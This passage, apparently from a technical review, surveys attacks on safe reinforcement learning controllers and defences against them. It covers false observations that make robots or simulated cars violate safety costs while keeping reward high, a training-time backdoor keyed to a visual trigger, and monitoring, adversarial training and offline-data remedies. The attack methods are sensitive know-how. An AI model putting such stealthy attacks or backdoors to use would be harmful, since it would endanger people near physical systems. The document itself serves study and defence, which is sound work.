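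Zhu and colleagues found a different ranking in a second task, in which six agents control the parts of a running robot called HalfCheetah. The robot incurs a cost when it comes too close to a moving obstacle. Here the attacks that raised the reward caused the highest cost for all four algorithms. A plausible reason is that running forward earns reward and also brings the robot closer to obstacles. In the hand task, by contrast, moving one finger too far may do little to help turn the objects. Zhu and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the difference between the Run and Circle tasks.

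The paper's own attack, MinMax, chooses harmful actions for the compromised agents on the assumption that the rest of the team will try to compensate. It then searches for false observations that produce those actions. When three agents in the MAPPO-Lag team were compromised, cost reached 21.4 under the version of MinMax designed to raise it, compared with 18.6 under the maximum-cost attack, and the team's reward stayed slightly above normal.

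A larger perturbation budget did not always make the attacks stronger. With two or three compromised agents, MinMax was most effective at a budget of about 0.06. In the hand task, the attacks took roughly 0.4 to 0.7 seconds to compute per step, which would be too slow against a robot that acts many times a second.

### An attacker with only recordings

Fan and colleagues studied an attacker with much less access than the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks require. This attacker has 20 recorded episodes of safe behaviour and can practise in a matching environment that gives the task reward. During the attack, it can read and alter each observation. It cannot access the victim's networks or the true cost signal, or test how the victim would respond to a false observation before using it.

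The attacker learns three things from the recordings and practice runs: a score for how much a situation differs from the safe recordings, a substitute for the victim's policy, and a model that predicts the next observation. It then searches for the false observation that makes the substitute choose an action whose predicted result is least like the safe recordings.

Fan and colleagues tested this attack on agents that Liu and colleagues had released for Car-Run, Car-Circle, Drone-Run and Drone-Circle. At the largest budget for each task, it raised the mean cost over episodes of up to 300 steps as follows:

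| Task | Largest budget | Cost without attack | Cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 0.20 | 0.10 | 256.62 |
| Drone-Run | 0.20 | 0.00 | 256.14 |
| Car-Circle | 0.20 | 1.14 | 124.80 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.05 | 0.16 | 54.82 |

The attacker's limited access matters more at small budgets. With a budget of 0.05, the attack raised the cost in Car-Run only to 1.88, whereas Liu and colleagues, with the same budget but full access, reached 184 in shorter episodes. Fan and colleagues also included a simulated driving task, MetaDrive, and tried three budgets in each of the five tasks. Their attack caused more cost than random noise in 12 of these 15 cases, and more than both the maximum-cost and maximum-reward attacks in seven.

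In MetaDrive, the car incurs a cost of 1 for each step above 10 km/h. Without an attack, its mean return was 256.5 and its mean cost was 0.01. Under attack at the largest budget, its mean return was 246.7, only 4% lower, and its mean cost was 11.93. The attack narrowly misses the 2022 definition of stealthiness because the return fell slightly at every budget, but few operators would notice the change. The harm was also modest, since the car was speeding for an average of about 12 steps in an episode that can last 1,001. Collisions and driving off the road end the episode without adding to the cost.

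Fan and colleagues argue that a good reward can hide worsening safety. They also cite Drone-Run, where the agent's return rose from 829 to 964 and its cost rose from 9 to 256 as the budget grew. But the agent's return without an attack was 1,137, so anyone who knew its normal performance would have seen a drop of at least 15%. This example therefore supports their argument less well than MetaDrive does.

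Keeping a controller's own recordings secret may not protect it. Fan and colleagues repeated the attack on the four robot tasks using recordings of a different safe agent doing the same task. Across 33 combinations of agents and budgets, the resulting cost was a median of 1.03 times the cost with the victim's own recordings. In Car-Run, where violations are rare, the attack sometimes failed with the victim's own recordings but worked with another agent's.

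### When a crash lowers the total cost

The table stops at a smaller budget for Drone-Circle because early endings make the total cost misleading above 0.05. As the budget grew from 0.01 to 0.20, the drone's average cost per step rose from 0.092 to 0.264, and the share of episodes that ended early rose from 4% to 94%.

An attack that causes a cost of 0.092 per step gives a total of about 28 over a full episode of 300 steps. An attack that causes 0.264 per step but ends the episode after 50 steps gives a total of only 13. The second attack would look half as harmful by total cost alone, even though it makes violations almost three times as frequent and ends the flight.

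The same effect may explain part of the 2022 results for Drone-Circle. The maximum-reward attack cut the drone's reward by 83% and caused a total cost of only 20, the lowest for this attack in any of the six tasks. Drones that stopped flying early would have both low reward and low cost. This is a guess, because Liu and colleagues did not report how long the episodes lasted.

### A trial on a physical robot

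Fan and colleagues also attacked a small wheeled robot, the ROSMASTER R2, on an indoor track. They had trained its controller on the robot itself with PPO-Lagrangian. The controller receives 128 numbers that summarise the camera image, along with the robot's forward speed and turning rate. The attacker alters these numbers, not the camera image, so a real attacker would have to break into the robot's perception software.

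Each run covered up to 300 steps. Under attack, the robot left the track in 17 of 19 runs, and half of the attacked runs lasted no more than 93 steps. It stayed on the track in all 20 runs without an attack and in all 5 runs with random noise of the same size. Two action-difference attacks that used the same substitute policy drove it off the track in 4 of 10 and 6 of 15 runs.

Fan and colleagues counted every step the robot missed after leaving the track as a violation, so that runs that ended early would not look safer than they were. By this measure, the robot violated its limits on 65% of steps when attacked and 9% when not.

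An attack that used the victim's real cost critic drove the robot off the track in only 3 of 10 runs. The critic's estimate hardly changed across the observations the attack could produce within its budget, and the attack mainly made the robot slow down. As in the 2022 tests, the quality of the critic limited how well an attack aimed directly at cost could work.

The trial shows that false observations can make a physical robot unsafe, but it does not test whether raising the reward would also make it unsafe. The robot earns at most 1 per step and loses 10 for leaving the track, which also ends the run. A run that ended after 93 steps therefore earned at most 83, while a full run could earn up to 300. Fan and colleagues did not report a maximum-reward attack on the robot.

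### Unsafe behaviour planted during training

An attacker who supplies the agent can train it to behave safely until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. This is called a backdoor attack, and it does not require the attacker to interfere with the agent's observations later. In *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, Jiang, Liu and Kong planted safety violations in agents that learned from rules in a formal logic, but their attack also aimed to make the agent fail its task.

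In *PNAct*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) designed a backdoor that keeps the agent's reward high. Their simulated robots have to reach a goal while avoiding hazards, with a cost limit of 25, and the trigger is five vases arranged in a cross. The attacker trains two teachers, a reckless one on reward alone and a safe one with a safe reinforcement learning algorithm. A new agent then learns to copy the reckless teacher and avoid the safe teacher's actions when the trigger is present, and to do the reverse when it is absent. Ideally, the reckless teacher would be the unsafe policy with the highest reward, which in a tempting problem is a tempting policy.

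Guo and colleagues tested 45 combinations of robot, safe algorithm and trigger frequency. The trigger raised the mean reward in 44 of them and pushed the mean cost above the limit in 41. For one agent, the reward rose from 21.0 to 24.3 and the cost from 22.9 to 55.2. The cross of vases used as the trigger was not particularly dangerous in itself, since an ordinary safe agent on the same task had a cost of 28 without it and 31 with it.

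The effect was small in a few combinations, where the triggered cost was between 25 and 26, barely over the limit. All four failures came from agents that had encountered the trigger least often in training, about once every 20 or 25 episodes. But ordinary safety tests would have caught almost none of these agents, because without the trigger the mean cost was within the limit in 44 of the 45 combinations and 25.6 in the other.

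## Training agents to withstand these attacks

An agent can withstand false observations by reacting to them less, or by staying far enough from danger that its reactions do no harm. A driving agent with the best safe policy does neither, because it speeds up whenever it sees open road, and it uses its entire cost allowance. Liu and colleagues tried to protect agents through adversarial training, in which an agent learns while its observations are under attack.

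### Learning under attack

The goal is a policy that earns as much reward as possible while keeping its cost return at or below $\kappa$ under every attack within the perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues train for this in a loop:

1. The current policy runs in the simulator while the maximum-cost or maximum-reward attack alters what it observes.
2. PPO-Lagrangian updates the policy and the multiplier on these episodes, with the altered observations as input.
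3. The reward and cost critics learn from the same episodes, but with the true states as input.
4. The program raises the budget $\epsilon$ slightly, rebuilds the attack from the new critics and returns to step 1.

The attack budget rises linearly to the level used in the 2022 attack tests. Liu and colleagues start small because a strong attack early on can keep the agent from exploring and make it too cautious.

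Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, describe the same difficulty in ordinary reinforcement learning. An agent learns nothing about resisting attacks if they are too weak, but if they are too strong it cannot do the task and gets no feedback to learn from. The right strength also depends on where the agent is. For example, bad observations may do little harm in an open area but make it impossible to cross a narrow bridge. Schott and colleagues therefore adjust the attack to each situation so that a set fraction of the gap between the normal and the worst-case return stays achievable, whereas Liu and colleagues use a single budget for all states.

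They also prove that the standard way of estimating returns still works under a fixed attack, because each round of updates shrinks the largest error by at least the factor $\gamma$. During training, however, the attack changes whenever the critics or the policy do. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) points to this problem in ordinary reinforcement learning, where a learned attacker's training treats the agent as fixed although the agent keeps changing. The proof applies to each evaluation step but doesn't show that the whole loop ends in a safe policy.

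Training one agent took between four hours and seven days on four processors. Liu and colleagues list the long training time as a limitation, since the program has to compute an attack whenever it collects data. They also warn that training may become unstable in more complex problems.

### What each attack can guarantee

Liu and colleagues state what follows if a policy $\pi$ stays within the limit under one of their two attacks. Here $\nu$ is any observation adversary with the same budget.

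- If $V_c^{\pi \circ \nu_{MC}} \le \kappa$, then $V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} \le \kappa$ for every $\nu$. The policy is safe under all attacks of that size.
- If $V_c^{\pi \circ \nu_{MR}} \le \kappa$, then $V_r^{\pi \circ \nu} \le V_r^{\pi^*}$ for every $\nu$. No attack of that size makes the policy tempting.

The guarantee for the maximum-cost attack follows from the attack's definition, because no other attack with the same budget can produce a higher cost. The guarantee for the maximum-reward attack relies on the lemma that tempting policies are never safe. If the policy is safe under this attack, it is not tempting, so its reward return is at most that of $\pi^*$. No other attack with the same budget yields more reward, so none can make the policy tempting either. As before, this argument requires the corrupted policies to belong to the set $\Pi$ over which $\pi^*$ is optimal.

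A policy that no attack can make tempting may still be unsafe under attack. To see this, give the driver a third action, swerving, which earns no reward and has a cost of 1 at crossings and 0 on open road. Swerving is never better than going slowly, so the constrained optimum at $\kappa = 1$ still has returns of (22, 1). Now consider a badly trained driver that swerves when it sees open road and goes slowly when it sees a crossing:

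| Shown on open road | Shown at crossings | $V_r$ | $V_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open road | Crossing (no attack) | 5 | 0 |
| Crossing | Crossing | 10 | 0 |
| Open road | Open road | 0 | 5 |
| Crossing | Open road | 5 | 5 |

The maximum-reward attack makes this driver see a crossing everywhere, so it always drives slowly, incurs no cost and passes the test. As guaranteed, no attack brings its reward return near 22. But the maximum-cost attack makes it swerve at every crossing, which gives a cost return of five times the limit.

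With only the two original actions, the tests always give the same result. Going fast at a crossing is then both the most rewarding action and the only dangerous one, so both attacks show the driver whichever observation makes going fast there more likely. Training against the maximum-reward attack therefore protects well when dangerous actions bring more reward, as in the Run tasks, where most violations come from speeding. It protects less well against accidents that bring no reward.

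### The results of 2022 and their price

If an attacker completely controls the original driver's camera, the driver is safe only if it goes fast at most one time in five, whatever it sees. This lowers its reward return from 22 to 14, even when nobody attacks it.

A limited attacker need not make the driver do any worse. Suppose the camera again produces a score from 0 for open road to 1 for a crossing. A driver that always goes fast at scores below 0.5, and goes fast one time in five at higher scores, has returns of (22, 1) under every attack with a budget below 0.5. This works because open road and crossings look very different. In a Run task, a speed just below the limit looks almost the same as one just above it, so the robot can't separate safe from dangerous situations as clearly.

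The table compares the undefended agents of 2022 with agents that Liu and colleagues trained against the maximum-reward attack. The cost limit is 5.

| Task | Normal reward, undefended | Normal reward, trained | Cost under maximum-reward attack, undefended | Cost under maximum-reward attack, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 561 | 498 | 184 | 0.04 |
| Drone-Run | 346 | 226 | 79 | 6.6 |
| Ant-Run | 703 | 596 | 121 | 1.6 |
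| Car-Circle | 447 | 275 | 89 | 1.7 |
| Drone-Circle | 707 | 358 | 20 | 2.4 |
| Ant-Circle | 187 | 123 | 81 | 3.0 |

The cost under attack fell sharply in every task, and only Drone-Run stayed above the limit. But the training also reduced the agents' rewards when nobody attacked them. Four of the six agents lost more than a third of their normal reward, and the drone in Drone-Circle lost about half, although Liu and colleagues describe the rewards as high in most tasks.

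The Car-Run figures suggest that the trained car had learned to leave a margin below the speed limit more than to ignore the attack. The maximum-reward attack raised its reward from 498 to 552, or about 11%, almost the same percentage gain as for the undefended car. Reward in this task is roughly proportional to speed, so the trained car apparently still sped up under attack. But it normally drove more slowly, so the attack only brought it up to about the undefended car's usual speed, just under the limit.

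Agents trained against the maximum-cost attack stayed within the cost limit under that attack in all six tasks, but under the maximum-reward attack they exceeded it in five, with mean costs between 5.3 and 13.5. This would contradict the guarantee if the maximum-cost attack were exact. The attacks in the experiments depend on learned critics and only approximate the true maximum, so an agent that stays within the limit under one of them is not guaranteed to do so under others.

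Training with random noise gave much weaker protection. In Car-Run, agents trained this way still had a cost of 184 under both attacks, as if they had no defence.

The reward lost through adversarial training also depends on how much the undefended agents earn. Liu and colleagues repeated the training on Car-Circle with the FOCOPS algorithm. The undefended agents had a normal reward of 304 and a cost of 49 under the maximum-reward attack. Training against the maximum-cost attack reduced that cost to 0.6 and the normal reward to 269. Training against the maximum-reward attack left the normal reward at 306. However, the undefended FOCOPS agents earned about a third less than the undefended PPO-Lagrangian agents, so they had less reward to lose.

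### Penalising changes in action

Another approach is to teach the agent to act the same way on slightly different observations. Liu and colleagues adapted such a method from ordinary reinforcement learning and called it SA-PPOL. The agent collects its experience without any attack. The program then computes a false observation $\nu(s)$ for each recorded state $s$ and adds a penalty to the training objective:

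$$D_{KL}\left[\pi(\cdot \mid s)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid \nu(s))\right].$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the agent's action probabilities are the same for both observations and grows as they become more different. The program holds $\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ fixed as the target and changes only how the agent responds to $\nu(s)$.

The original version of SA-PPOL, which uses false observations from the action-difference attack, preserved about 85% or more of the normal reward in every task. But under the maximum-reward attack, its agents exceeded the cost limit in all six tasks, with mean costs from 12 in Car-Run to 123 in Ant-Run. In Car-Run, the penalty did make the agent less responsive to the attack, which raised its reward by only 6%, compared with 11% for the undefended car. But the agent normally drove faster than the adversarially trained car, so the smaller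 increase still pushed it over the speed limit.

Training with false observations generated by the maximum-reward attack failed in three of the six tasks. Compared with undefended agents, the normal reward fell from 346 to 0.3 in Drone-Run, from 187 to 0.6 in Ant-Circle, and from 703 to 114 in Ant-Run.

Liu and colleagues explain that the attack looks for observations that prompt more rewarding actions, and the penalty then makes the agent respond to them as it does to the less rewarding original observation. For the best safe driver, the attack shows open road at a crossing. The penalty makes the driver treat open road more like a crossing, so $a$ falls from 1 towards 0.2. On open road the attack leaves the observation unchanged, so the penalty there is zero and only the reward pulls $a$ back up. This slowdown at least protects the driver from attack, but a robot that is still learning to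 fly or walk may lose the useful behaviour it has just discovered.

The maximum-cost attack can cause the same problem, because dangerous actions in a tempting problem are often rewarding too. SA-PPOL with that attack failed in Ant-Circle, where its normal reward was 0.65. Adversarial training has no such penalty. The agent may respond to a false observation in any way that earns reward within the cost limit, and it experiences the consequences during training.

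### The retest of 2026

Fan and colleagues tested the agents that Liu and colleagues had released, using their own attack, which learns from recordings of safe behaviour. Each figure is the mean cost over 50 episodes at a budget of 0.10:

| Agent | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 97 | 43 | 66 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-reward | 67 | 29 | 210 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost | 65 | 43 | 108 |
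| Training with random noise | 72 | 47 | 259 |
| SA-PPOL, action-difference | 56 | 15 | 29 |
| SA-PPOL, maximum-cost | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| SA-PPOL, maximum-reward | 31 | 14 | excluded |

These results nearly reverse the 2022 ranking. Adversarial training gave only modest protection on CarCircle and appeared to make matters worse on DroneRun, while SA-PPOL with the maximum-cost attack had almost no violations on either. Fan and colleagues excluded the last DroneRun agent because it received almost no reward even without an attack, which is consistent with the training failure in 2022.

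The retest used an attack budget of 0.10, which is twice the car's training budget of 0.05 and four times the drone's 0.025. The 2022 guarantees would therefore not apply even if the agents had met the conditions for them exactly. An agent that leaves room for an attack of one size can easily fail against a larger one. The retest is still informative because a real attacker has no reason to stay within the training budget.

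Fan and colleagues also tested only one trained agent per setting, whereas Liu and colleagues averaged over five. The difference between two rows may therefore reflect luck in training as much as the defence.

The DroneRun column doesn't establish that adversarial training made the drone more vulnerable. The undefended drone had a lower cost (66) than the adversarially trained ones, but the attack worked unusually badly against it. Random noise of the same size raised its cost to 129, and a version of the attack that used the drone's own gradients raised it to 267. The undefended drone could therefore be at least as unsafe as the others.

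The best SA-PPOL results should also be treated with caution. On CarCircle, the cost rose from 0.8 to 7.5 when Fan and colleagues used the agent's own gradients. In 2022, agents trained by the same method had mean costs of 91 under the maximum-cost attack and 88 under the maximum-reward attack, at half the budget. The released agent may be unusually good, or the newer attack may be bad at finding its weaknesses. On DroneRun, the agent with zero cost had a normal return of 553, less than half the undefended drone's 1,137.

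The attack also worked on defended agents when Fan and colleagues built it from recordings of the undefended ones. It caused more cost than random noise did in 40 of 54 combinations of task, defence and budget.

They also tried spoiling the recordings by adding noise or replacing a quarter or half of the episodes with random behaviour. This reduced the attack's effect in 14 of 15 cases on DroneCircle. On CarCircle the cost ranged from 0.71 to 1.25 times its previous value, and on DroneRun it rose at least 2.4-fold at budgets up to 0.10. Spoiling the DroneCircle recordings also made them much less useful for legitimate uses. An agent trained to imitate them earned a reward of at most 387, down from 740.

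### Estimating the worst case directly

An agent trained against one attack may still be vulnerable to a more damaging one. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *TCRL*, try to avoid this by estimating the worst possible cost without building an attacker. For each state, their method calculates a range that contains every action the policy could take on any observation within the attack budget. A critic then estimates the cost return if the agent always takes the most dangerous action in that range, and training keeps this estimate below the threshold. If the estimate is accurate, the agent would be safe under every attack within that budget, which is the stronger of the two guarantees.

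The paper correctly defines the estimate with a maximum over the possible actions, but its training formula has a minimum, which would estimate the best case. The minimum is probably a misprint.

Xu and colleagues address attacks that build up over time, such as a slowly brightening light shining into a car's camera. They assume the attacker studies past rewards, learns what produces them and then pushes them down. Their method therefore adds two limits on the agent's rewards. One keeps rewards at nearby steps from being strongly correlated, and the other keeps the entropy of recent rewards, a measure of how varied they are, from changing quickly.

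These limits do not address an attacker that raises the reward. If an attacker shows the driver open road everywhere, the driver earns 3 at every step. Once the window of recent rewards contains only 3s, their entropy is zero and stays zero, no matter how many crossings the driver speeds through.

The experiments did not include the maximum-reward attack. Under the maximum-cost attack, the TCRL agents had a higher cost than agents trained against that attack in all four tasks:

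| Task | TCRL, normal reward | TCRL, reward under attack | TCRL, cost under attack | Adversarial training, cost under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 669 | 754 | 15.6 | 8.6 |
| Ball-Run | 1,032 | 1,155 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| Car-Circle | 161 | 178 | 7.6 | 2.7 |
| Car-Run | 760 | 862 | 0.7 | 0.4 |

The attack also raised the TCRL agents' reward by 11% to 13% in every task, and in three of them it pushed the cost above the limit of 5.

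TCRL did better against the attack that Xu and colleagues designed, which builds up over time and tries to lower the reward while raising the cost. Its agents had a mean cost of 0.2 to 3.8, compared with 0.4 to 29 for the adversarially trained agents. They also earned 6% to 18% more reward under this attack than without it. Xu and colleagues take this as a sign of robustness, since the agents normally give up some reward for safety. But the higher reward also means that the attack failed at one of its two aims, so it was probably far from the worst case.

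They then removed each part of the method in turn. Without the worst-case cost estimate, the cost under their attack rose in all four tasks, to 28 in Ball-Run and 21 in Car-Run. Without the reward limits, the agents earned less, but the cost fell to zero in two tasks and rose only slightly in the other two. The agents' safety therefore seems to come from the cost estimate.

### Safety margins

A simpler precaution is to train the agent to a stricter limit than the one it has to meet. Suppose the driver goes fast with probability $1 - (1-b)x$ when its camera gives the score $x$. An attacker with budget $\epsilon$ can lower the score at crossings to $1 - \epsilon$, which raises the cost return from $5b$ to $5(b + (1-b)\epsilon)$. To stay within $\kappa = 1$ at a budget of 0.1, the driver needs $b$ to be about 0.11 instead of 0.2, which the designer can achieve by training it to a limit of 0.56.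 Its normal reward return is then 21.1, only 0.9 lower than without the margin.

At attack budgets above 0.2, tightening the cost limit isn't enough to protect this kind of driver. Even with $b = 0$, an attack with a budget of 0.3 produces a cost return of 1.5. A low cost without an attack doesn't protect an agent that reacts strongly to its observations, so when the attack budget is large enough, the agent also has to react less.

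Fan and colleagues found evidence for margins in CarRun. Cars trained with FOCOPS, but not trained to resist attacks, drove more slowly than the PPO-Lagrangian car and had normal returns of 721 to 794, compared with 853. They had no violations at attack budgets up to 0.10, even when the attack used their own gradients. At a budget of 0.20, their costs were between 29 and 68, while the PPO-Lagrangian car's was 257.

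A margin that is enough for one attack may be too small for another. In the 2022 tests, the maximum-cost attack raised the mean cost of FOCOPS agents in Car-Run to 27 at a budget of only 0.05.

A designer can also place a check between the policy and the robot. *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes a check that sets a cost limit for each step based on the remaining cost allowance, the remaining time and the situation. It changes any proposed action that would exceed the limit. This could stop the driver from speeding through a crossing after it has used up its allowance. But if the check relies on the same camera as the driver, an attacker who shows open road will fool both.

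### Monitoring cost as well as reward

The maximum-reward attack is hard to notice if operators watch only for falling rewards. Suppose a roadside camera, which the attacker can't alter, records every fast crossing. The best safe driver speeds through a crossing on 10% of steps, and on 50% if an attacker shows it open road everywhere. An alarm that goes off at seven fast crossings in 20 steps would detect this attack in 94% of 20-step periods and would raise a false alarm in about one in 400 periods without an attack.

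More patient attacks take longer to detect. If the attacker fools the driver at one crossing in eight, the share of steps with a fast crossing rises only from 10% to 15%. The operator needs about 320 steps of data for that rise to be three standard errors above normal. The same test on the driver's rewards would need about 860 steps, because the change in rewards is smaller relative to their ordinary variation.

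Zhu and colleagues suggest comparing the cost an agent predicts with the cost that occurs. This would expose the attack on the driver even sooner. When the driver sees open road, it predicts no cost at that step, so a single fast crossing on the roadside camera would show that something is wrong. They also suggest extending penalties on changes in action to teams of agents, but they tested neither idea.

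*Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a related method, in which an agent detects an attack from deviations in its value estimates. The paper proves that an adapted version of the method works even when the attacks are sporadic. It also compares the time the agent needs to learn to detect an attack with the time an adversary must study the system to mount one the agent cannot detect.

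Monitoring is harder when the cost counts only rare events. If one fast crossing in 10,000 led to a collision and the monitor recorded only collisions, it would record one every 100,000 steps normally and one every 20,000 steps under the full attack. Several collisions would have to happen before the difference became clear. Recording all fast crossings instead would give a warning within a few dozen steps.

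## Learning from data recorded by tempting policies

An agent can also become unsafe by learning from recordings of unsafe behaviour, even if nobody attacks its observations. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed set of recordings and never acts in the world during training, so it avoids the accidents of learning by trial and error on a real road. Offline safe reinforcement learning adds a cost limit.

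### Staying close to the recordings

The agent can't try out an action that the recordings don't contain, so its estimate of that action's reward or cost may be badly wrong. Most methods therefore keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, write the usual form of the problem as

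$$\max_\pi V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \kappa \quad \text{and} \quad D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) \le d.$$

Here $\pi_\beta$ is the behaviour policy that produced the recordings, $D$ measures how far the agent's policy departs from it, and $d$ is the largest departure allowed.

Suppose the recordings come from the always-fast driver and $D$ is the largest difference in any action probability. With $d = 0.3$, the learner has to speed through at least 70% of crossings, so its cost return is at least 3.5. It can meet the limit of $\kappa = 1$ only if $d$ is at least 0.8. If $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, no finite $d$ is enough, because the divergence is infinite if the learner ever takes an action the recorded driver never took.

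Some methods, including the one Yao and colleagues study, replace the fixed limit $d$ with a penalty for departing from the recordings. A multiplier on the cost could in principle rise until it outweighed that penalty. But the learner would also have to predict that driving slowly at a crossing incurs less cost, and the always-fast driver's recordings contain no examples of slow driving there.

### Tempting and conservative datasets

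Yao and colleagues use the 2022 paper's class of tempting policies to classify datasets. They call a dataset tempting if a tempting policy recorded it, and conservative if a conservative policy did. They argue that both kinds are common because designers rarely have an optimal policy to collect data with.

Staying close to the dataset makes a learner break the limit if the dataset is tempting and give up reward if it is conservative. For example, with recordings of the always-slow driver and $d = 0.3$, the best safe learner has $a = 0.3$ and $b = 0.2$, for a reward return of 15 instead of 22.

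Yao and colleagues also bound how far the learner's cost return can be from that of the constrained optimum:

$$|V_c^{\pi} - V_c^{\pi^*}| \le \frac{2C_m}{1-\gamma}\Big(D_{TV}(d_D, d^*) + \mathbb{E}_{s \sim d^*}\big[D_{TV}(\pi(\cdot \mid s), \pi^*(\cdot \mid s))\big]\Big).$$

$D_{TV}$ is the total variation distance, and $d_D$ and $d^*$ are the distributions of states in the data and under the constrained optimum. On the driver's road, these distributions are the same, so only the difference in behaviour matters. A learner that always drives fast differs from the best safe driver by 0.8 at crossings and by 0 on open road, for an average of 0.4. The bound is then 8, while the true difference in cost return is 4. The gap comes from the factor of 2 in the bound, which is unnecessary because costs are never negative.

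The bound shows only that a mismatch allows a violation. For example, a learner that always drives slowly has no cost, even though it differs from the best safe driver by 0.6 on average, more than the always-fast learner does. The proof also assumes that the states a learner visits lie between those in the data and those of the optimum, an assumption that Yao and colleagues state without proof.

### What selecting and reweighting can't supply

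The simplest remedy is to discard the unsafe recordings. In *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) released DSRL, a collection of over 75,000 recorded episodes from 38 tasks. They trained many agents under different cost limits and thinned out near-duplicate episodes, so the recordings cover a wide range of costs and rewards. Averaged over five Run and Circle tasks, agents that imitated all the recordings had a cost of 3.35 times the limit. Imitating only the safe recordings reduced this to 0.84 times the limit, but also lowered the normalised reward from 0.57 to 0.48.

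A gentler approach is to keep every recording but give the better ones more weight. Neither approach helps with the always-fast driver. Every crossing in its recordings is fast, so any weighting still puts all the weight on fast crossings.

Reweighting can fail even when the data include slow crossings. Suppose the recorded driver slows down at one crossing in ten. If the learner could weight single steps, it could reproduce the best safe driver's behaviour by counting each slow crossing 36 times as much as a fast one. But the scheme Yao and colleagues tested gives all the steps in an episode the same weight, so it can only favour some drives over others. In a thousand recorded drives with 50 crossings each, even the most cautious drive would probably have only about 13 slow crossings, while the best safe driver averages 40. In their tests, reweighting worked when the recordings covered the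 whole range of behaviour, but not on tempting data.

### Generating safer data

Yao and colleagues' method, OASIS, instead creates new recordings. It uses a diffusion model, a network that learns to turn random noise into realistic data through many small corrections. The method has four steps:

1. The diffusion model learns to produce short sequences of states. During training it receives each recorded sequence's reward and cost totals, so that it can later aim for chosen totals.
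2. Three other models learn to infer the action from two successive states, and to predict the reward and cost of a step.
3. The designer picks a target reward and a target cost at or below the limit. The diffusion model generates sequences for those targets, and the other models fill in the actions, rewards and costs.
4. An ordinary offline algorithm, BCQ-Lag, trains an agent on the generated data alone.

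OASIS aims to stitch together good parts of different recordings. It could not help a learner that has only the always-fast driver's recordings either, because they contain no slow crossing. The tempting datasets in the experiments were less extreme, since they still contained a few safe episodes.

In 2024, Yao and colleagues tested the method on six tasks with a cost limit of 20, training three agents per task. Each entry in the table gives the reward as a share of the highest in the data, then the cost as a multiple of the limit, so a cost above 1 violates the limit. The last three columns show results for the same learning algorithm on different data. The comparison generator is a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), an older type of generative model.

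| Task | Imitating the recordings | BCQ-Lag on the recordings | BCQ-Lag on CVAE data | BCQ-Lag on OASIS data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Run | 0.55 / 2.04 | 0.51 / 1.96 | 0.25 / 1.40 | 0.28 / 0.79 |
| Car-Run | 0.94 / 1.50 | 0.96 / 2.31 | 0.88 / 0.00 | 0.85 / 0.02 |
| Drone-Run | 0.62 / 3.48 | 0.76 / 5.19 | 0.21 / 2.80 | 0.13 / 0.79 |
| Ball-Circle | 0.73 / 2.53 | 0.76 / 2.62 | 0.49 / 1.39 | 0.70 / 0.45 |
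| Car-Circle | 0.59 / 3.39 | 0.79 / 3.25 | 0.60 / 1.77 | 0.76 / 0.89 |
| Drone-Circle | 0.82 / 3.29 | 0.88 / 3.90 | 0.01 / 3.31 | 0.60 / 0.25 |

BCQ-Lag exceeded the cost limit in every task when it learned from the original recordings and in none when it learned from OASIS data. The CVAE produced much the same data whatever its targets were, and agents trained on that data were unsafe in five tasks. The improvement therefore seems to come from generating data with a low cost target, not from using synthetic data as such.

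In some tasks, keeping costs down meant giving up much of the reward. In Drone-Run, the OASIS agents earned only 13% of the highest recorded reward. Some agents also exceeded the cost limit even though the average cost was below it. The mean cost was 0.89 (standard deviation 0.59) in Car-Circle and 0.79 (standard deviation 0.54) in Drone-Run. With only three agents per task, spreads that large are possible only if at least one agent in each task exceeded the limit.

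In Ball-Circle, a generated dataset less than 2% the size of the original was enough to train a good agent. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that generating the data slows training, and that eliminating violations remains difficult with imperfect recordings.

### Dropping reward from the update

Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, leave tempting data as they are and change how the agent learns from them. Their agent imitates the recorded actions, but gives each action a weight of

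$$\exp\left(\frac{A_r - \lambda A_c}{\tau}\right).$$

The reward advantage $A_r$ is how much more reward the action leads to than the policy's average in that state, and $A_c$ is the same for cost. The temperature $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. For tempting data, Koirala and colleagues drop the reward term and use $\exp(-A_c/\tau)$. They reason that the recorded behaviour already earns at least as much reward as the constrained optimum, so the agent only has to make it safer.

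This can give the driver the constrained optimum. Suppose the recorded driver always speeds on open road and slows down at one crossing in ten. Speed on open road doesn't affect cost, so the learner keeps $a = 1$. At crossings, going slowly reduces the cost by 1, and a temperature of about 0.28 lowers $b$ from 0.9 to the optimal 0.2. However, the cost limit doesn't appear in the weights, so the designer has to find a suitable temperature by trial. At a temperature of 0.5, for example, $b$ would be about 0.55.

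Another weakness in the argument for ignoring reward is that a recorded driver can earn a high total reward and still miss some that it could have collected safely. For example, a driver with $a = 0.5$ and $b = 0.9$ is tempting, with returns of (24, 4.5). If the learner lowers $b$ to 0.2 and leaves $a$ alone, its reward return is 17, well below the optimum of 22. An update that ignores reward does nothing to steer the learner toward the safe reward that the driver missed.

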